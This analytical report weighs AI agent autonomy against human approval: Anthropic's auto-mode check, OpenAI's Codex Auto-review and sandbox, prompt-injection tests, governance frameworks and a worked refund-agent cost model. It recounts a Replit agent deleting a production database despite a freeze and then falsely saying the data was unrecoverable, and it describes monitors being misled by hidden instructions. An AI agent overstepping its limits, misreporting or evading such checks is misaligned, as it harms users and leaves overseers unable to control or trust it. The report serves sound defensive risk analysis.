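The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions Anthropic's systems flagged. Suppose the same number of sessions, 63, caused serious harm in each mode. If the systems flagged 1,000 sessions with manual approval and 2,625 with the check, perhaps because those with the check ran longer, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic could remove this ambiguity by publishing the rate of serious harm among all sessions, or per thousand actions.

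The 25% increase in pull requests is even weaker evidence of benefit. Keen and productive developers were probably the first to adopt auto mode, and the number of code changes is a poor measure of benefit.

Anthropic compared the check with inattentive reviewers, which is the right baseline for choosing a default because most people who click through prompts will keep doing so. But the comparison doesn't show that the check is better than a careful reviewer, and Anthropic didn't test whether people would read the prompts if there were far fewer of them.

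Some outside evidence supports the check. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples of bad behaviour. After Anthropic improved the check, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and it also did better on attacks Anthropic had never seen. However, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker results for the March version under deliberately difficult conditions.

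Willison accepted that the check was better than constant prompts but noted that it still missed 11% of the planted commands. He wanted more independent confirmation that it protected against hidden malicious instructions, and he preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Another reason to limit access this way is that all customers who rely on the default check share its weaknesses.

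### Exceptions for infrastructure and business customers

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In March it said the check was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such changes.

Under the formula, careful review is worth its cost only when the possible loss is large enough. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 95% of dangerous actions but spends 30 seconds on each request, at a cost of $0.60. If a dangerous action costs $20,000, the reviewer prevents an average loss of $1.90 per action. That is only $0.12 more than the check prevents, which doesn't cover the $0.60. If a dangerous action could take down a company's main service and cost $2 million, the reviewer prevents $12 more than the check. With these assumptions, careful review is the better choice when the possible loss is above $100,000.

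This works only if the reviewer is careful. An engineer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands is worse than the check, however large or small the loss.

Some of Anthropic's customers save human review for the actions that matter most. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, uses auto mode for most jobs but checks each action himself when Claude works on production infrastructure. He told Vorwerck that he weighs the time saved against the mistakes Claude could make and "how catastrophic that would be". The Nuro engineer reviews anything Claude writes to colleagues about their code, and a manager at Garner Health set the check never to approve messages to other people. These messages are unlikely to cost $100,000, but they can't be taken back once someone has read them.

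On August 14, Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. It left the check optional for large organizations and for customers who use Claude through its programming interface or a cloud provider, saying administrators needed time to review the change. The delay is sensible because an employee who enjoys fewer interruptions may be putting company or customer data at risk without the authority to accept that risk. Administrators can choose a default for the whole organization or turn auto mode off.

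The delay was short, and by September 28 a new version of Claude Code had made auto mode the usual starting point (Aleinikov, 2026, *Claude Code Modes Compared*). Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* confirms that this version no longer limits the default to individual and team plans. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps on individual and team plans, and promised to email administrators of large organizations before changing their default.

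Anthropic left settings alone if an administrator had fixed them, and it asked some users who had chosen another default whether they wanted to switch. It gave users who had never chosen a default the automated check and notified them. In effect, Anthropic accepted the remaining risk on behalf of these users, although they would bear most of the loss if the check failed.

### OpenAI's choice for Codex

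OpenAI had the same problem with its coding agent, Codex, and released a similar check, called Auto-review, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Codex normally runs in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks its access to the internet. It needs approval only for actions that go beyond these limits, and with Auto-review a second AI agent approves or refuses them.

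In an illustrative example from OpenAI's own use, Codex took 10,000 actions, and 9,280 of them stayed inside the sandbox. With manual approval, Codex would have stopped for each of the other 720. Instead, the reviewing agent approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative to four of the refused actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions in OpenAI's tests. Anthropic's check caught about 83% in March, but these results don't show which check is better, because OpenAI used synthetic examples and Anthropic used real ones. OpenAI warns that testers misled Auto-review, and that it can't be relied on to stop a model that hides its intentions.

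Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material could take control of Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Because there were only 72 different scenarios, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the success rate of a new kind of attack against Anthropic's models at roughly 4%, rather than the 0.4% that 720 independent failures would give.

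The test is also better evidence about Anthropic's models than about its check, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded when the models ran without any check. Trajectory Labs left out some of the protections in both companies' own browser tools, and OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

The more important difference is that Codex relies on the sandbox first. Reviewers make harmful actions less likely, but a sandbox limits the damage from any they miss. OpenAI (2026) says it requires its own staff to run Codex inside the sandbox, blocks some websites, requires approval for unfamiliar ones, and logs what Codex does. In November, *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) still described limits on file and network access as part of how Codex runs commands.

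Claude Code also has a sandbox, but Anthropic considers sandboxes hard to maintain because users have to adjust them for each new capability. A sandbox also can't protect the files inside it. A company that can manage the setup would do well to use both, and to keep anything it can't risk losing outside the sandbox.

### A deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's production database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr.

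Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without his approval. But the agent still had the access to delete the database, so his protection depended on the agent following instructions. Afterwards it told him he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, including 158 confirmed incidents of harm. Of the cases where it was clear whether the user recovered from the damage, 40% involved a permanent loss. The share among all accidents is probably lower, because people are more likely to write about a permanent loss than about a file they quickly restored. In September 2026, a developer claimed that Claude Code had deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds,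 according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development and production databases, make changes easier to undo, and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. None of these measures requires a person to notice a dangerous request among hundreds of harmless ones.

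According to Replit, the agent now edits a development database, and each published app has its own production database. But when the user publishes a new version, Replit also applies any structural changes the agent has made, such as deleting a table, to the production database. Publishing is therefore a good time for the user to stop and review the agent's work.

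## Decision frameworks for deploying AI agents

The makers of coding agents chose a default level of autonomy for their customers. An organization that wants an agent to issue refunds, run payroll or answer IT requests has to set that level itself. Several published frameworks can help, but most of them sort agents by risk and offer little guidance on weighing that risk against the benefit.

### Five frameworks compared

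The Knight Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* classifies agents by how much their users have to do. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a briefing from a business research centre, instead classifies the decisions an organization might hand to an agent.

The other three frameworks cover the whole deployment process. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) is a playbook produced with the consulting firm Capgemini. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint advice from six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

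| Framework | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides | Is benefit weighed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Institute levels | The user's role; for a certificate, also the agent's tools and surroundings | A level from 1 to 5 and, under a proposal, a certificate | The developer; an outside body would certify | No |
| MIT matrix | How ambiguous a decision is, and how costly a mistake would be | One of four ways to divide the decision between people and AI | Business leaders, with a named owner for each agent | No |
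| Singapore framework | Five factors that affect severity and five that affect probability | Limits, checkpoints and a judgment on whether the remaining risk is tolerable | Senior leaders set the permitted uses; other teams carry them out | Yes, but without a method |
| World Economic Forum playbook | The task, permissions, risk tier, expected value and test results | A signed record of what the agent may do | A deployment owner and a risk owner | Partly; it calls for a written statement of expected value |
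| Cybersecurity agencies' guidance | The sensitivity of the task, the agent's access and likely attacks | A restriction to low-risk tasks, and a list of controls | The organization, which should define who owns the risk | No; containing risk comes before efficiency |

NIST, the US standards agency, launched a programme in February 2026 to develop standards for AI agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST also released a concept paper on agents' identity and authorization. This work can help an organization control what an agent has access to, but the organization still has to decide whether the agent should have that access.

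### The user's role and the proposed certificates

At level 1 of the Knight Institute's scale, the user does the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2, the user and the agent divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part. A level 3 agent plans and does the work but consults the user along the way. A level 4 agent asks only when it gets stuck or needs approval for an important action. At level 5, the user can watch the agent and switch it off but can't otherwise intervene.

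The levels are useful for describing a working relationship, but they don't measure how much authority an agent has. An agent that pays refunds by itself and asks an employee about any above $200 is at level 4. An agent that asks only about refunds above $20,000 is also at level 4, though it could do far more damage.

The essay concedes that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. It makes exceptions for agents in closed environments and for tasks so complex that human intervention would worsen the result.

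It also proposes autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would give an outside body the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the agent stays at or below that level. The outside body would also run its own tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new environment.

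A retailer buying a refund agent could use such a certificate as evidence that the agent will stop and ask when it should, but the certificate wouldn't show how often it pays the wrong person.

The essay suggests assigning a level by giving an agent a set of tasks without help, then adding help in each round until it reaches a target success rate. An agent that succeeds in the first round counts as level 5. This seems to conflict with the essay's main argument that developers can choose autonomy separately from capability. A highly capable agent might pass the first round even if its developer had designed it to consult users in normal use. A more useful test for a certificate would check whether the agent asks before taking important actions it could complete alone.

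### Sorting tasks by risk

IMDA's severity factors include an agent's access to sensitive data and whether people can reverse its actions. Its probability factors include the complexity of the task and the agent's exposure to outside systems. The factors have no weights, so two managers could use the same list and reach different conclusions.

Dayos, an automation company whose experience IMDA describes, turned similar factors into a rule for its own IT requests. It scored each type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits some of them every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to fix it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

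Dayos considers every action in the first group reversible, but that group includes password resets and access requests. If the agent lets in an impostor, Dayos can cancel the access but can't recover data the impostor has already copied. An organization should check that it can reverse the consequences of an action as well as the action itself.

MIT CISR sorts decisions by only two factors, ambiguity and risk. A decision is ambiguous if the data don't clearly determine the answer, and risky if a mistake would be costly or hard to reverse. Organizations should automate decisions that are neither. When a decision is risky but not ambiguous, AI can act within strict limits while people handle the exceptions. People and AI can experiment together on decisions that are ambiguous but not risky, and executives should lead on those that are both.

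One NZ, a telecommunications company with more than 50 AI agents, lets some of them act for customers, for example by upgrading a phone plan. Its leaders require that the company never get a customer's price wrong, and they use that rule to decide which actions need a person.

An agent's classification can depend on whether the organization assesses one action or all of them together. A single $50 refund looks routine because the rules cover most cases and a mistake costs little. But an agent that makes the same mistake thousands of times can cause a large loss, which puts its work in the category that needs strict limits. Classifying the agent's total authority is safer than classifying a typical action.

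The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In one of their scenarios, an attacker breaks into a scheduling tool connected to a customer support agent and then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. Taken strictly, this advice would rule out most refund agents, since they handle money and customer records. The rule is easy to apply, but it could also stop an organization from using an agent whose worst failure it could easily recover from.

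### Where benefit comes in

IMDA tells organizations to weigh an agent's risks against its benefits before anything else. It gives detailed advice about risk but almost none about measuring the benefits or comparing the two.

The World Economic Forum asks organizations to write down the value they expect from an agent before committing to it, whether that is greater efficiency, a new capability or less risk. The stated purpose is to weigh this value against the cost of governing the agent, but the organization also has to count the harm the agent might do. Before widening an agent's authority, the organization should have evidence of its value in use, such as faster work or accuracy compared with people's, and should consider what the agent costs to run.

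The cybersecurity agencies recommend "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and tests mature, according to a passage quoted by TinyFish, an AI company. This advice is sensible when nobody knows how likely a serious failure is. But some efficiency gains are worth some risk, and the advice doesn't help an organization decide how much risk to accept.

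Three of the frameworks include checking whether an agent is needed at all. IMDA points out that software following fixed rules may suit some tasks better, and the World Economic Forum recommends ordinary automation if people can specify every step in advance. The cybersecurity agencies suggest looking for lower-risk solutions, including dropping tasks that have little value. A retailer might be able to handle half of its requests without an agent by using a simple rule, such as refunding any unopened item returned within 30 days.

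### Who decides, and whether the frameworks work

Under the World Economic Forum's playbook, two named people must sign before an agent goes live. The deployment owner answers for the agent's results, and the risk owner accepts the risk. They sign again if the agent's authority or circumstances change significantly. The Forum recommends planning for disagreements between the people responsible for operations and risk, but lets each organization choose who settles them. A sensible default is to withhold the authority until both agree.

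IMDA divides responsibility more widely, among senior leaders, product teams, cybersecurity staff and users. This reflects how large organizations work, but makes it harder to tell afterwards who accepted a particular risk. One NZ names a single business owner for each agent, such as the chief financial officer for an agent that reconciles financial records.

Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

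None of the five documents reports a test of whether its framework improves organizations' decisions. The World Economic Forum lists faster deployment and lower risk among its intended outcomes. MIT CISR interviewed 27 executives at nine companies and predicts that companies that divide decisions well will move faster and reduce risk.

IMDA's document has the most practical detail, with case studies from more than a dozen organizations, but these mostly describe what the organizations did rather than measure the results. Dayos, for example, replaced its old IT request system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but its case study gives no error rate for the agent.

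An organization could test a decision framework by giving several teams the same description of an agent and asking each to apply the framework separately. If the teams reach different decisions, the framework gives them little guidance. If they agree, they could all still be wrong, so the organization should also compare their estimates with what happens later.

### A procedure in seven steps

The most useful parts of these frameworks can be combined with an expected-value calculation:

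1. Choose the baseline. Include cheaper options, such as a fixed rule or approval of large payments only.
2. Measure the benefit against that baseline, after subtracting the cost of supervision and ordinary mistakes.
3. Describe the worst credible loss, and estimate how much autonomy adds to its probability.
4. Limit that loss with controls the agent can't override.
5. Name the person who may accept the remaining risk. This should not be someone whose budget gains from the decision.
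6. Widen the agent's authority in stages, and decide beforehand what evidence each stage must produce.
7. Write down what would end the agent's authority, who can stop it, and who would take over its work.

For the fourth step, IMDA prefers controls built into the system to instructions in the agent's prompt, because the agent may not follow instructions. For example, Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its payroll. Each month, the human resources director caps the total payment at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks each action and blocks any that exceed the agent's authority.

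An agent shouldn't gain authority by asking another agent for help. Under the World Economic Forum's rule, an agent acting on another's request has only the permissions that both agents have. If a refund agent that may pay up to $200 asks for a payment from an agent that may pay up to $10,000, the payment agent may pay only up to $200 for that request.

The cybersecurity agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person when the stakes are high. The agents should preferably run on different models, so they are less likely to miss the same errors.

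The rollout of coding agents by GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, is an example of the sixth step. In October 2025 GovTech gave the agents to its own employees for use on lower-risk systems, without connections to outside tools. It used this period to build central monitoring and test its controls. It then began extending the agents to developers in other government agencies, with vendors and contractors to follow.

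### The procedure applied to a refund agent

Suppose a retailer receives 10,000 refund requests a month, for an average of $50 each. An agent proposes a decision on each request and an employee reviews it. Each request costs $1.50 to handle, plus an average of $0.36 in wrong refunds that the employee misses. If the agent acted alone, each request would cost $0.20 to handle, plus an average of $0.60 in wrong refunds.

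| Monthly cost | With review | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| Handling requests | $15,000 | $2,000 |
| Wrong refunds | $3,600 | $6,000 |
| Total | $18,600 | $8,000 |

Autonomy saves $10,600 a month, even though wrong refunds rise from 72 to 120, because the employees' reviews cost $13,000 and prevent $2,400 in wrong refunds.

This calculation leaves out the possibility of many related mistakes. A customer might discover a message that gets the agent to refund orders nobody has returned, and post it online. If the agent paid 8,000 false claims before anyone noticed, the retailer would lose $400,000. Employees reviewing each request would probably have noticed the pattern much sooner. If autonomy adds a 3% chance of this loss each month, the expected cost is $12,000 a month, which would leave the retailer $1,400 a month worse off than with review.

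The retailer could limit the loss instead of keeping the reviews. Suppose its payment system lets the agent pay out at most $20,000 a day, and an employee compares refunds with returned goods every two days. The agent pays out about $17,000 on an average day, so it would seldom reach the limit. If every payment between two checks was wrong, the retailer would lose at most $40,000. The expected cost falls to $1,200, and autonomy is worth $9,400 a month.

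The $20,000 daily limit works only with regular checks. Without them, the agent could lose $400,000 in 20 days.

A limit on payments also doesn't help customers whose valid requests the agent refuses, so the retailer should have an employee decide any request the agent wants to refuse. If these requests and those that exceed the daily limit total 1,000 a month, sending them to employees reduces the saving by $1,060. If the regular checks cost another $1,200, autonomy is still worth $7,140 a month.

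The retailer should also compare this plan with reviewing only the 1,000 largest requests, which might account for 40% of the money. Those reviews would cost $1,300 and prevent $960 in ordinary mistakes. If they also stopped every false claim among the large requests, the worst loss would fall to $240,000, and the retailer would gain $3,060 a month compared with reviewing everything. But people exploiting the agent could keep their claims small, in which case the worst loss would still be $400,000 and the retailer would lose $1,740 a month compared with reviewing everything.

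### How much depends on the 3% guess

The 3% is a guess, so the retailer should see how the result changes with other values. The table shows the monthly gain or loss from autonomy, before the $2,260 that the safeguards cost:

| Added monthly chance of the large loss | No limit on payments | Loss limited to $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +$8,600 | +$10,400 |
| 1% | +$6,600 | +$10,200 |
| 3% | −$1,400 | +$9,400 |
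| 5% | −$9,400 | +$8,600 |
| 10% | −$29,400 | +$6,600 |

Without the limit, autonomy stops being worthwhile when the monthly chance of the worst loss exceeds 2.65%, which is $10,600 divided by $400,000. Over a year, a monthly chance of 2.65% comes to about 28%, and 3% comes to about 31%. Nobody can estimate the risk of a new kind of failure that precisely, so the calculation can't settle whether autonomy is worthwhile. The size of the loss is also uncertain, and at a 3% chance, a worst loss of $350,000 instead of $400,000 would make autonomy slightly better than review.

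With the limit in place, autonomy remains worthwhile unless the monthly chance exceeds 26.5%, or about 21% after including the cost of the safeguards. The retailer can therefore grant autonomy without knowing whether the true chance is 1% or 10%.

The limit may be worth having even if the risk is small. If the chance of a $400,000 loss is 1% a month, autonomy looks profitable on average without the limit, but the retailer would have about an 11% chance of that loss within a year. A business that couldn't survive the loss shouldn't rely on the average.

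The limit also affects who should make the decision. Just as the US military leaves decisions about higher risks to more senior officials, the retailer could let its finance director accept a possible loss of $40,000 but require the board's approval for $400,000. The head of customer service, whose budget would benefit from the savings, should supply the estimates but not decide whether to accept the risk.

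### What a limited trial would settle

The retailer could begin by letting the agent decide 1,000 randomly chosen requests a month. With refunds limited to $2,000 a day and checked every two days, it would risk about $4,000 between checks. If employees also examined every refund afterwards, the trial would cost slightly more than it saved.

One month would probably be enough to show whether ordinary mistakes are common enough to justify reviewing every request. If employees found 12 wrong refunds among the 1,000, the agent's true error rate would probably be between 0.6% and 2.1%. Reviewing every request to prevent these mistakes would pay for itself only if the rate exceeded 6.5%. Even if employees had found only 40% of the mistakes, the estimate would be about 3%, still well below that threshold. The trial would also show what the agent costs to run and how many requests it passes to employees.

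A trial would reveal much less about the chance of a large loss. A three-month trial would have a 97% chance of passing without one if the true monthly chance was 1%, and an 86% chance if it was 5%. A retailer that first thought these two figures equally likely would lower its average estimate only from 3% to about 2.9%. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, it would need more than nine years without a large loss to be 95% confident that the monthly chance was below 2.65%. With the limit and the other safeguards, it needs to rule out only a monthly chance above 21%, which would take about 13 months without a large loss.

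Those months would also have to resemble future ones. A small trial may not attract people looking for ways to cheat the agent, and a trial that ends in October won't include the returns that follow Christmas.

The retailer can learn more by trying to cause the failure in a copy of the system. Its staff could try to persuade the agent to pay false claims, give it an outdated returns policy, and tell it to make payments above the daily limit. The World Economic Forum recommends rehearsing alerts and supervisors' interventions in this kind of test environment.

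These tests would show whether the payment system stops at the limit and how long it takes someone to notice a problem and switch the agent off, though not how often real customers will attack the agent. The decision depends much more on the first two facts than on whether the monthly chance is 3%.

### When to take the authority back

The retailer should decide before the trial what would make it restore human review. It might do so if a payment gets past the limit, or if a two-day check finds more than $2,000 in wrong refunds, about five times the usual amount. The agent should also lose its authority whenever nobody is available to do the checks, and return to the trial stage after a change of model or a major change to the returns policy.

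When an organization retires an agent, the World Economic Forum recommends cancelling its access to other systems and handing its tasks to a person or another system. The retailer therefore needs enough people who still know how to handle refunds. If employees cost $40 an hour, reviewing 10,000 requests takes about 325 hours a month, the work of about two full-time employees. A retailer that has dismissed or reassigned both of them may keep using a faulty agent because nobody is available to take over its work.
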